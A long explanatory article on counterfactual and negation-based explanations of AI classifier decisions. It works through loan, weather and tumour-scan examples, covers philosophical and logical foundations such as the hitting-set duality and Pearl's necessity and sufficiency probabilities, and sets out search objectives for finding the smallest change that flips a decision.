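# Counterfactual and negation-based explanations of AI decisions

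## What does it mean to explain a decision by what would have changed it?

A counterfactual explanation of an AI decision states how the input would have had to differ for the system to decide otherwise. A typical example is "If your savings had been £2,000 higher, the bank would have approved your loan." Counterfactual explanations belong to a family of methods that explain an outcome by negating or altering its conditions. A condition is anything that holds in the actual case and could be changed, such as a figure on a form, a phrase in a prompt, an object in a photograph, or a pattern of activity inside a neural network. Researchers use these methods to tell people why a system turned them down, to look for bias, and to find out what a large model responds to when nobody can tell from its parameters.

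### One refused loan, three answers

Suppose a bank uses a simple program to decide on loans. An applicant earns £30,000, has savings of £4,000 and asks for £10,000. These three figures are features, the pieces of information the program takes as input. The program combines them into a score. With all amounts in thousands of pounds, the score is income plus twice the savings minus the sum requested, which gives 30 + 8 − 10 = 28. The bank has set a threshold of 32, the lowest score that earns approval, so the program refuses the loan. A program that sorts inputs into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse", is called a classifier.

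When the applicant asks why the program refused them, there are at least three true answers. The first is a list of feature weights. If the average applicant earns £35,000, has £8,000 saved and asks for £10,000, the average score is 41. This applicant scores 13 points less, 8 because of savings and 5 because of income, while the sum requested makes no difference. The second answer is a rule that the program refuses anyone who earns £30,000 or less, has under £6,000 saved and asks for at least £10,000. The third is the counterfactual that, with savings of £6,000, the applicant would have scored 32 and the program would have approved the application.

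The applicant cannot tell from the weights alone what would have been enough. The sum requested has a weight of zero because it was exactly average, yet a request for £6,000 would also have succeeded. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, make a related point with two invented systems. In the first, either of two features is enough for a positive decision. In the second, both must be present. SHAP, a popular method that divides an output among the features, gives each feature a weight of one half in both systems. But changing the first system's decision requires removing both features, while removing either one changes the second's. The paper also lists three separate counterfactual explanations for a credit refusal: the loan was larger than average, the applicant's income was lower than average, and the applicant's credit-bureau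 scores were lower than average.

Each applicant can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The decision boundary separates the inputs that get one result from those that get another. For the bank's program, it is the flat plane where the score is exactly 32. A flip is a change from the actual result to a different one, and it happens when a change in the features moves the point across the boundary. The bank's program has only three features, but the text classifiers that David Martens and Foster Provost studied count every word or phrase as a feature, which makes tens of thousands to millions of them. An input with that many features is high-dimensional, and the boundary through its space can bend in ways that nobody can draw.

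### What makes such an explanation a good one

The most basic requirement is validity, which means that the proposed change must flip the output when someone reruns the model. Researchers often report validity as a rate. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), for example, computes the share of people for whom the proposed change produces the decision they wanted.

An explanation is minimal if the change it describes is no larger than needed to flip the decision, under a stated measure of distance. Which change is smallest depends on the measure. The refused applicant could have flipped the decision with £2,000 more in savings or £4,000 more in income. In pounds, the savings change is smaller. But if savings typically vary by £1,000 among the bank's applicants and incomes by £10,000, the savings change is two typical differences and the income change is less than half of one, so income becomes the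 smaller change. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, divides minimality into proximity (how far the values move) and sparsity (how many features move). The two can conflict, since slight changes to fifty features may leave the values closer to the original than one big change to a single feature, but be much harder to explain.

Another criterion is plausibility, which means that the changed input could occur in the data the model is meant for. A loan model might approve a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of employment, but no such applicant can exist. *CEL* (2026), a library and benchmark of counterfactual methods, measures plausibility by fitting a separate statistical model to the data and computing how probable the changed input is under it, so the measurement is only as reliable as that second model.

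These three criteria concern the changed input, but explanations can also be judged by what a reader learns from them. An explanation that is faithful, meaning that it matches what drives the model's output, can still be useless. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out that a printout of a model's raw weights is perfectly faithful, yet hardly anyone could predict anything from it. They proposed measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's output on changed inputs. For example, if a language model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say "yes" for penguins too, and this prediction can be checked by asking the model. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading models of the time, such predictions were right about 80% of the time on yes-or-no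 questions. People's ratings of an explanation's correctness and coherence did not correlate with how well it helped observers predict the output. An observer might have guessed right without the explanation, so *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the predictor answer first without it and then with it, and measures the difference.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in behaviour that nobody had planted. When asked to explain a short script, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers returned by a function whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". It made this error in 26 of 30 runs. If the names misled the model, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. With the names "a" and "b", and the arithmetic unchanged, the error appeared in 1 run of 30. Language models usually sample their answers, so a flip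 often appears as a change in how frequently an output occurs, and one run before and after the change would be weak evidence.

### Why this rather than that

Philosophers of explanation have argued that a question like "Why was I refused?" is usually about both what happened and some alternative that the questioner has in mind. Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, uses a famine in India as an example. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but not why India starved rather than another country that had the same drought. To explain that, one might cite the government's failure to store food. Both the drought and the failure to store food caused the famine, and the alternative determines which of them answers the question.

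Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, imagines a classifier that correctly labels a picture of a crow. An explanation of that label could list the beak, feathers, wings and feet. But an explanation of why the classifier chose "crow" rather than "magpie" should leave those out, since magpies have them too, and mention that a magpie would have white plumage.

Sometimes the alternative is another actual case. The refused applicant may ask why the bank approved her sister, who has the same income and asked for the same sum, and the answer is that her sister has £10,000 saved. If she asks instead about a colleague who has only £4,000 saved but earns £40,000, the answer is the colleague's income, even though her own application is unchanged. Miller distinguishes questions about actual cases from those about an imagined outcome, and reported in 2021 that he knew of no work in explainable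 AI that addressed questions about actual cases.

People who ask why a system made a decision do not always name the alternative they have in mind, which makes explanation tools harder to design. Shen and Huang (2021), in *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, repeat an example from earlier work in which "Why did the system choose to hire X?" may mean rather than not hiring X, or rather than hiring Y. An answer to the first question would describe X's qualifications, while an answer to the second would compare X with Y. Their survey also suggests that such questions used to get little attention. Of 218 papers on explaining language-processing systems from 2015 to 2020, three focused on counterfactual explanations, although 16 of the 43 user questions in a standard collection were about what a system did not or could not do.

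### Where the idea came from

David Lewis laid the philosophical groundwork. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), he argued in 1973 that a cause makes a difference from what would have happened without it. To say when "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true, he compared possible worlds by how closely they resemble the actual one. If A is possible, the sentence is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. Talk of the "closest" changed input in machine learning descends from this idea, but uses a distance formula instead of Lewis's similarity between worlds. Philosophers have since found serious counterexamples to simple versions of the theory, and some of these also apply when the "event" is a classifier's output.

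Lewis also proposed that we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a cause of the first that would not have been a cause of the second. He went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him, and that invitation would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Lipton objected that this condition is too permissive. If Oxford had invited Lewis as well, the Monash invitation would still meet the condition but would no longer explain his choice. In 1990 Lipton therefore required an explanation to cite an actual difference between the two cases, meaning a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the alternative. By that standard, a low income cannot explain why the bank refused one applicant rather than another if both earn the same.

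MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, let its users ask why it had not done something. The modern methods start with *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014), a paper about keeping advertisements off objectionable web pages. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal from the document changes its class. For one page classified as adult content, the set was six words, including "welcome". That word looked odd until Martens and Provost noticed that adult sites often greet visitors with a notice asking them to confirm their age. This is the simplest form of explanation by negation, since it only removes evidence.

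Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, allowed features to take any new value and applied the idea to the legal question of whether the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Their example was a loan refused at an income of £30,000 that the lender would have granted at £45,000. Much of the appeal was that a lender can give this explanation without revealing how its model works, and the applicant can use it without understanding the model. Even the small network they trained to predict law students' grades had 941 weights. They found the changed input by having a computer search for the one closest to the original that produces the target output.

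Most later work has followed that pattern, perhaps too closely. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation and find that nearly all existing methods produce only one. That type gives new values that would be enough to change the decision in the particular case.

### The model and the world

"With savings of £6,000, the program would have approved you" is a claim about the program, and anyone who can run the program can check it in a second. Running it can't show whether the applicant, as a person, would have repaid the loan with those savings. For example, an applicant who reaches £6,000 by borrowing £2,000 from a brother for a week would be approved but would be no more likely to repay.

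Wachter and colleagues state explicitly that their counterfactuals describe only what a system "believes", which need not be true. In their example, someone considers a person trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The judgment would change if the birthday were different, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Fernández-Loría and colleagues likewise limit their causal claims to how the system's inputs affect its decision. These effects are unusually easy to establish, because one can change an input and see whether the decision changes. When the model has picked up something real, people can also learn about the world from an explanation of the model, as in the "welcome" example. But showing that the model is right about the world requires separate evidence.

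A decision can also depend on more than a prediction. A lender may approve someone with a fairly high chance of default if the interest rate is high enough to make up for the risk. A different interest rate could then reverse the decision without changing the estimated chance of default, and the explanation would be about the lender's profit.

### Three meanings of "latent variable"

Some uses of flips aim at hidden factors, or latent variables. In general, a latent variable is a factor that influences the input, the model's internal state or the decision but is not itself an input feature. The term can be confusing because the literature uses it for three different things.

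In the statistical sense, it is a real-world factor that influences the data. For example, job security affects both what people earn and what they save, but the bank's form doesn't record it.

In work on images, the term usually refers to the coordinates of a generative model, a program that has learned to turn a list of numbers into realistic pictures. Researchers change one or more of these numbers and give the altered picture to the classifier they want to explain. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) includes a diagram that shows the attributes people can name, the latent space, the generator and the classifier as separate parts. The coordinates belong to the generator, and what they encode depends on its design. According to *LeapFactual* (2025), some generators mix information relevant to the class with everything else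 in their coordinates, while others receive the class separately and use the coordinates only for the rest.

The term can also mean a direction inside the explained network. Each layer turns the input into a long list of numbers, and certain combinations of these numbers may track a recognisable property. Sparse autoencoders, one of the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested, split the list into components and attach a short description to each.

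A flip can point to any of the three, and it is easy to make mistakes when inferring one from another. Suppose a classifier labels portraits "retired" or "working". A researcher changes one coordinate of a generator, the face becomes wrinkled and grey, and the label flips to "retired". The flip alone doesn't show that the network relies on age. If the same coordinate also added reading glasses, because age and glasses tend to go together in the generator's training photographs, the network may be responding to the glasses and have no internal direction for age. To find out, the researcher would have to edit the glasses alone or intervene directly on the network's activity, though neither experiment would show why people retire.

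## If a condition is negated and the outcome changes, what has been shown?

If negating a condition changes the decision while everything else stays the same, the condition made a difference in that case. This does not show that the condition was enough to produce the decision on its own. A condition may also have contributed to the decision even if negating it changes nothing.

A rule with three yes-or-no conditions is small enough that every combination can be checked. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and low debt, or has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the applicant can't. As a formula, the condition for approval is (income high AND debt low) OR guarantor.

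Rosa has a low income, low debt and no guarantor, so the bank refuses her. It would have approved her if she had a guarantor, or if her income had been high, since her debt is already low. Her low income and her lack of a guarantor are therefore each a necessary reason for the refusal, meaning that negating either one guarantees a different decision. Neither is a sufficient reason, one that settles the decision whatever the other conditions are, because the bank would approve someone with a low income who has a guarantor, and someone without a guarantor who has a high income and low debt. Together the two reasons are sufficient, because the bank refuses anyone with a low income and no guarantor, whether their debt is low or high.

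Negating a second condition can undo the effect of negating the first. Rosa has a low income and low debt, and the bank refused her a loan. It would have approved her if her income had been high, but not if her debt had been high too. The explanation "You would have got the loan with a high income" is therefore true only if her debt stays low.

### When no single change flips the decision

Tom has a high income, low debt and a guarantor, and the bank approves his loan. His income and debt together would have been enough for approval, and so would the guarantor alone. Negating any one of the three conditions therefore leaves the decision unchanged, and someone who tested them one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered. This is overdetermination, in which separate conditions or sets of conditions are each enough to produce the outcome.

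The "but-for" test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, fails here. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) give the example of two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. Either match alone would burn the forest down, so neither passes the test. The paper uses Halpern's definition of "actual cause", which has three requirements. First, the conditions and the outcome must both have occurred. Second, some change to the conditions must remove the outcome, if necessary while certain other facts are held as they actually were. Third, no smaller set of those conditions may meet the first two requirements. By this definition, the two matches are jointly a cause of the fire. Tom's approval has two such causes: the guarantor together with the high income, and the guarantor together with the low debt.

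The clause about holding other facts fixed handles cases like that of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so the but-for test again identifies no cause. But Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives.

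Programs can work this way too. Suppose Tom's bank looks for a guarantor first and skips the income and debt checks if it finds one. The guarantor then led to the approval, and Tom's income and debt played no part. Another program might run every check and return exactly the same decisions. A tester who sees only inputs and decisions can't tell the two apart, and would have to look at the steps in between. (Neural networks can also contain backup components that take over when others are switched off.)

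Overdetermination also affects what should count as a full explanation. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, three voters all vote for a candidate who needs only one vote. They accept voter A's vote alone as an explanation of the win, because it is sufficient and is part of an actual cause. An earlier definition by Mothilal and colleagues required an explanation to contain an entire cause in every situation where it applies, so it would accept only the three votes together. Image classification is often overdetermined in the same way. A classifier may recognise a cat from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur, and it would be odd to insist that an explanation of the label include all of them.

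### Sets that flip and sets that fix

Negating one condition at a time can miss causes, so one has to consider sets of conditions. The table gives the minimal sets for both applicants, those from which no condition can be dropped.

| | Minimal sets whose negation flips the decision | Minimal sets that fix the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa (refused) | {low income}, {no guarantor} | {low income, no guarantor} |
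| Tom (approved) | {guarantor, high income}, {guarantor, low debt} | {guarantor}, {high income, low debt} |

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that each column determines the other. A hitting set shares at least one element with every set in a collection. The sets that fix a decision are the minimal hitting sets of those that flip it, and the reverse also holds. Tom's guarantor appears in both of his flipping sets, so {guarantor} hits both. A hitting set without the guarantor needs the high income to hit one set and the low debt to hit the other, which gives {high income, low debt}.

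To prove the theorem, suppose a set of conditions that fixes the decision shares none with a set that flips it. Then we could change the flipping set while holding the fixing set constant, and the decision would have to both change and stay the same. So every fixing set shares a condition with every flipping set. Conversely, if we hold constant a set that shares a condition with every flipping set, no complete flipping set remains free, so changing the other conditions cannot flip the decision.

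Ignatiev and colleagues got the result from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on fault diagnosis. The statement "Rosa has these three features and the bank does not refuse her" contradicts the bank's rule. The smallest set of her features that preserves the contradiction is enough to guarantee the refusal. The smallest set that must be dropped to remove the contradiction contains the features whose change can reverse the refusal.

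The theorem can reveal mistakes. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a decision tree that predicts whether a reader will read or skip a book. It predicts "skip" for anything long. It predicts "read" for something short if it starts a new thread, or if it follows up an old one and the author is known. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, the paper gives "short" and "new" as the only minimal set that fixes the prediction, which is the set found by following the branch of the tree. But "short" and "known author" also fix it. The prediction flips if the item is long, or if it is both a follow-up and by an unknown author, and there are two minimal ways to hit both of these flipping sets, length with thread and length with author.

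*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, states that a feature belongs to some minimal fixing set exactly when it belongs to some minimal flipping set. Tom's low debt belongs to sets of both kinds, although negating it alone does not change the outcome, whereas Rosa's low debt belongs to neither. Membership in such a set is therefore a better test of whether a condition contributed than a single negation.

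Researchers still build on the duality, for example in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which illustrates it with a case similar to Rosa's. The theorem is very general, but finding the sets can take a lot of computation. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) argues that these logic-based explanations can be computed effectively only for restricted kinds of model, such as linear models, and are therefore unsuitable for image classifiers.

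### When a condition has several alternatives

Each of the bank's conditions has only one alternative, so negating a condition determines its new value. But a temperature that isn't mild could be hot or freezing. For features like this, the definition behind the duality is easy to satisfy. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) counts a set of features as flipping if the prediction changes when they take "some arbitrary" value, so one suitable value is enough, even if all the others leave the decision unchanged.

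Amgoud and Cooper show what can go wrong with a program that decides where to take a friend based on the weather and the friend's favourite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, the program chooses the mountain. If the weather had not been mild, it would have chosen the beach (if hot) or the cinema (if freezing). Mild weather is therefore a necessary reason for the choice, and so is the friend's taste for climbing.

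On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the program chooses the cinema. This decision has no necessary reason, because negating one or both of these conditions does not guarantee a different outcome. If the day were not freezing, it might be mild, and the program would still choose the cinema. If the friend did not like reading, she might like climbing, with the same result. If both conditions changed, the day might be mild and the friend might like skiing, and the program would again choose the cinema. Changing just one condition can still flip the decision if the weather becomes hot or the friend likes skiing.

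Amgoud and Cooper generalise from such cases with nine axioms, which are properties that one might want from a method for producing counterfactual explanations:

- Success: every decision gets at least one explanation.
- Non-triviality: no explanation is empty.
- Equivalence: cases with the same decision get the same explanations.
- Feasibility: an explanation contains only conditions of the actual case.
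- Coreness: it contains only conditions shared by every case that gets this decision.
- Sceptical validity: changing exactly the conditions in the explanation flips the decision, whatever their new values are.
- Novelty: an explanation contains only values that the actual case lacks.
- Strong validity: no case with the values in the explanation gets the original decision.
- Weak validity: putting these values into the actual case flips the decision.

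The impossibility theorem lists seven combinations of properties that no method can satisfy. One is success, feasibility and sceptical validity, as the freezing-day example with the reader shows. A method that must always answer using conditions of the actual case will sometimes have to name conditions whose negation does not guarantee a different outcome. Success, novelty and strong validity are also incompatible. Designers of explanation tools have to choose between always giving an answer and giving only answers that come with a guarantee.

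The remaining combinations produce five types of explanation. Two have the form "had E not been so, the decision would have been different", and three have the form "had E been so instead, the decision would have been different". Amgoud and Cooper call these last three sufficient reasons, but they are sufficient for a decision other than the one actually made.

| Type | What it states | Example |
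|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | No case without E gets this decision | Without hot weather, the program never chooses the beach |
| Local necessary reason | Replacing E with anything else flips this case | For the climber on a mild day, any other weather rules out the mountain |
| Global sufficient reason for a different decision | No case with E gets this decision | A freezing day and a taste for skiing together rule out the cinema |
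| Sceptical sufficient reason for a different decision | The same, but E contains only values that the actual case lacks | For the reader on a freezing day, hot weather rules out the cinema |
| Credulous sufficient reason for a different decision | E flips this case if everything else stays as it is | For the reader on a freezing day, a taste for skiing would lead to the mountain |

The last example holds only because the day is freezing. On a mild day, the program sends friends who like skiing to the cinema.

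Nearly all existing tools produce credulous sufficient reasons, including those that search for the closest input. According to Amgoud and Cooper, such tools differ only in how they rank the candidates. This type of reason is understandably popular, since it is the only one of the three local types that always exists. A classifier that can return at least two decisions must give a different result for some other input.

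Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons, where they exist, suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. For the climber on a hot day, "hot" is the only global necessary reason for choosing the beach, while there are eight global sufficient reasons against it. They base this view on earlier psychological findings that people prefer concise explanations. But when there are more than two outcomes, a short reason may not show people how to get the one they want. Someone who wants to go to the mountain learns from "hot" how to avoid the beach but could still end up at the cinema.

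Amgoud and Cooper are harsher about definitions like that of Ignatiev and colleagues. If features have more than two values, those definitions guarantee that some change will flip the decision but don't say which one, so they consider the result useless to a person. That seems right for someone who wants to act on an explanation. Not knowing the specific change matters less to a developer who wants to know which features a decision depended on, because the duality also holds for features with many values.

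### Degrees of necessity and sufficiency

So far a condition has either been necessary or not. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, defined probabilities for both properties. The probability of necessity applies to cases in which the condition and the outcome both occurred. It is the probability that the outcome would have failed to occur if someone had removed the condition:

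PN = P(no outcome if the condition were removed | condition present, outcome occurred)

The probability of sufficiency starts from cases in which neither occurred, and asks how likely the outcome would have been if someone had introduced the condition:

PS = P(outcome if the condition were introduced | condition absent, no outcome)

These numbers are hard to estimate in medicine or economics because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the condition, but one can rerun a computer program on each case with the condition negated.

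Suppose 1,000 people apply to the bank. Ten have a guarantor, and only one of them would also qualify on income and debt. Another 90 qualify on income and debt without a guarantor, and the bank refuses the other 900. Pearl's probability of necessity for the guarantor is 9 in 10, because the bank would have refused nine of the ten without one. The probability of sufficiency is 1, because the bank would have approved all 900 refused applicants if they had had a guarantor.

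*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) takes up these ideas but defines necessity differently. It defines the probability of sufficiency as the share of cases with the condition that have the outcome, P(outcome | condition), and the probability of necessity as the share of cases with the outcome that have the condition, P(condition | outcome). It compares these to two standard measures of a detector's performance: precision, the share of its alarms that are right, and recall, the share of real events it catches. In the example, the guarantor still has a sufficiency of 1, but its necessity is only 0.1 because 90 of the 100 successful applicants had no guarantor.

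Both figures for necessity are correct, but they measure different things. Pearl's 9 in 10 measures how much people with a guarantor depended on having one, while the 1 in 10 measures how much approval depended on guarantors across everyone the bank approved. A reader told only that a guarantor was "90% necessary" could easily think that hardly anyone gets a loan without one.

Watson and colleagues turned their measures into a search procedure called LENS. The user chooses the population of cases to consider, the candidate conditions, an order of preference among them, and a threshold for sufficiency. LENS returns the most preferred conditions that reach the threshold and reports how many of the cases with the outcome they cover together. At a threshold of 1, with shorter conditions preferred, it would find that either a guarantor or a high income with low debt is sufficient for the bank's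 approval. Together, these two conditions cover all 100 approvals. At a higher threshold, fewer conditions usually qualify, so they cover fewer cases.

Watson and colleagues also use the framework to prove that a feature's weight in SHAP, the method described earlier, can be read as the average amount by which adding that feature to a random group of other features raises the group's sufficiency. This average includes both groups that settle the decision and groups that hardly affect it, while LENS identifies the ones that settle it.

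All these probabilities depend on the population. If more of the bank's applicants found guarantors next year, the share of approvals with a guarantor would rise even though the rule stayed the same. This dependence becomes a serious problem when one result is much more common than the other, as with medical scans.

### Explaining a decision by what is absent

One of Rosa's two necessary reasons is the absence of a guarantor. Doctors also use absences as reasons. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the lack of sputum and chills points to flu. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) adopted the medical term "pertinent negative" for something absent from the input whose presence would have changed the decision. They paired it with the "pertinent positive", a minimal part of the input that yields the same classification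 on its own.

They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, white strokes on a black background. Each pixel has a brightness, and black counts as absent. To find a pertinent negative, their method keeps all the existing strokes and looks for a small addition, called δ, that changes the class. It minimises the following sum, in which x₀ is the original image:

c · f(x₀, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

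The function f is the classifier's score for the original digit minus its highest score for any other digit, both measured on the altered image. The sum gets smaller as another digit's score overtakes the original's. Once that score is ahead by a margin κ, f stops falling, so widening the gap further does not reduce the sum. The next two terms keep the addition small. ‖δ‖₁ adds up the changes in brightness and tends to leave most pixels untouched, while ‖δ‖₂² adds up their squares and so penalises large changes to single pixels.

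The last term concerns plausibility and uses AE, an autoencoder, which is a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. It reconstructs ordinary digits well and strange ones badly, so a large gap between the altered image and its reconstruction suggests that the image doesn't look like a digit. The numbers c, β and γ set the weight of each term. The method tries several values of c and multiplies it by ten if a search fails to produce a flip.

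For one image of a 3, the method added a short horizontal line at the top, and the classifier then labeled it a 5. This explains the original label as partly due to the absence of that line. In other images, an added line changed the label from 4 to 9. Dhurandhar and colleagues also applied the method to a company's invoices, which a network had sorted into low, medium and high risk. Experts judged the explanations for 45 invoices and accepted about 95% of the pertinent negatives. One medium-risk invoice could have changed to either low or high risk. The method found that high risk was closer, and the pertinent negative it gave was that the vendor was not on a list of forbidden parties. An employee who wanted to know why the invoice wasn't low risk would have needed a different explanation.

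*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation. Unlike other counterfactuals, a pertinent negative can only add features, so it requires a clear definition of absence. In a drawing of a digit, a black pixel is a natural choice. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most typical pixel value as "no signal", which is more arbitrary, since a patch of that colour could be part of an object. They also expect pertinent negatives to help most when the classes are similar. A picture of a microwave lacks so many features of an aeroplane that listing them would overwhelm the reader.

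A classifier's "no tumour" label for a scan is even harder to explain, because the whole decision is about an absence. Many tools for explaining image classifiers cover parts of an image and look for a small region that is enough to preserve the label. They usually test this with only one covering value, such as black, so "sufficient" is a weaker claim here than it was for Rosa. If the classifier also labels a completely black image "no tumour", the tool can cover the whole scan without changing the label, so it can't single out any region. Chockler and Halpern add that such tools start by ranking pixels by importance. A tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, so every pixel is equally important.

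They also describe a problem with explanations based on probability. Fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumour in their lifetime. In scans from the general population, almost any pixel value goes with "no tumour" nearly all the time, so a single pixel would seem nearly sufficient to explain that result. They propose taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring probabilities very close to 1. The explanation would then have to cover all the likely tumour sites, much as a radiologist might point to the most suspicious regions and say why each is harmless.

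Their simplest proposal is a net of pixels spread across the scan, none of which could belong to a tumour, with gaps smaller than the smallest possible tumour. The hitting-set duality applies again, because every tumour that could have been there is a set of pixels whose change would flip the label, and the net shares a pixel with each of them. But the argument relies on knowledge of tumours, and the classifier's behaviour may not match that knowledge. If changing a speck too small to be a tumour can also flip the label, the net can miss it because the speck can fit between the net's pixels.

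Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025), in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, built a working tool, nito, for explanations of absence. They tried it on several datasets of solid tumours. The tool needs no access to the classifier's internals. It prepares an explanation template in advance from the classifier and a set of scans, then projects the template onto each new image. This saves work when a new scan arrives, but it also means that much of the explanation comes from the earlier scans and not from the patient's own.

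Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, start from the individual scan instead. They take the most similar scan that the classifier labelled "tumour" and find the pixels that were enough for that label. They then gradually shift a small patch of the healthy-looking scan towards those pixel values until its label flips. They tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled negative. With limits on how much an image could change, the best version of the method flipped the labels of 85% of the brain scans and, under looser limits, 67% of the skin images.

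The classifier had missed a tumour in one of the brain scans, and altering a small patch of the image changed its output to "tumour". The patches are not meant to look like real disease. If a harmless-looking smudge flips the label, the method has revealed a weakness in the classifier, possibly one that would defeat the net. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the altered images useful.

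### Changes that leave the decision as it was

An explanation can also be semifactual, meaning that it describes a change that would not have flipped the decision, such as "Even if your debt had been high, the bank would have approved your loan." Usually, the change moves the input towards the decision boundary but stops just short of it. All three single changes to Tom's application give true semifactuals. He could be told that he would have got the loan even without a guarantor, and that he would have got it even with a low income. But he can't combine the two, because the bank would have refused him if he had had both a low income and no guarantor.

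Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations*, proposed a different kind of "even if" explanation, which changes irrelevant features as much as possible to show that they don't matter. Formally, an alterfactual is the input farthest from the original that keeps the same prediction and the same distance from the decision boundary. Unlike a semifactual, which moves the input closer to the boundary, it moves the input parallel to the boundary.

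In one study, 113 people saw the decisions of an imaginary AI that detects forged documents. The AI labelled a document as forged if the text had at most 50 words, or if it had 51 to 150 words and was on light or medium parchment. The document's year had no effect. Participants saw counterfactual explanations, alterfactual explanations (which change irrelevant features to show that the decision stays the same), both or neither. They then predicted decisions and rated the relevance of each feature. Alterfactuals significantly improved their understanding, and taught them about different aspects of the system than counterfactuals did. The experimenters knew which features were irrelevant because they had invented the rules, but a tool for a real model would first have to find this out.

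Irrelevant features are difficult to define because a feature can be irrelevant to one decision and matter to another. It helps in some cases to require that changing the feature leave the distance to the decision boundary unchanged. For example, parchment colour makes no difference to the label of a 200-word document, but it determines how many words the document would have to lose before the AI called it a forgery. Changing the colour changes that distance, so colour does not count as irrelevant under this definition.

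This safeguard does not exclude Rosa's debt. If distance is the number of conditions that must change, she is one step from approval whether her debt is low or high, because a guarantor would be enough in either case. "Whatever your debt, the bank would have refused you" therefore meets the definition, although debt is part of the bank's rule. Mertes and colleagues suggest that telling people "no matter what your skin color is, the decision would not change" can establish that a system is fair in that respect. But if the bank's rule required light skin instead of low debt, the statement would still be true of Rosa, even though the bank would refuse some high earners without a guarantor because of their skin color.

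## How is the smallest change that flips a decision found?

Most tools search for the closest input that gets a different decision by solving an optimisation problem. The input they find depends on the measure of closeness and on the information about the model available to the search.

### The choice of distance

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income and savings, both in thousands of pounds:

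score = 0.05 × income + 0.10 × savings − 4

The lender approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 5 scores 2.5 + 0.5 − 4 = −1, so the lender refuses the loan. Another £20,000 of income or another £10,000 of savings would raise the score to zero, as would some combinations of smaller increases in both. The nearest point on the decision boundary, in straight-line distance, is (54, 13), which means £4,000 more income and £8,000 more savings.

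Adding up the changes in pounds gives a different smallest change, because the mixture then totals 12 and savings alone totals 10. If incomes typically vary by 20 among applicants and savings by only 2, the income change is one typical spread and the savings change is five.

| Measure of distance | Income +20 | Savings +10 | Income +4 and savings +8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20 | 10 | 8.9 |
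| Sum of changes | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Sum of changes, in typical spreads | 1 | 5 | 4.2 |

The applicant could therefore be told that the problem was income, savings or both, even though every row uses the same model and application.

### Wachter's objective

Wachter and colleagues look for the changed input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input, and y′ is the output the person wants. The squared term penalizes missing that target, d is the distance between the two inputs, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search can use the same kind of algorithm that trains a network, but it adjusts the input instead of the model's weights.

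For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the features k. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the "typical spread" in the example. It is the median distance between the cases in the data and the feature's median, so a few extreme cases hardly affect it. Adding absolute changes also keeps explanations short, as it did in the search for pertinent negatives.

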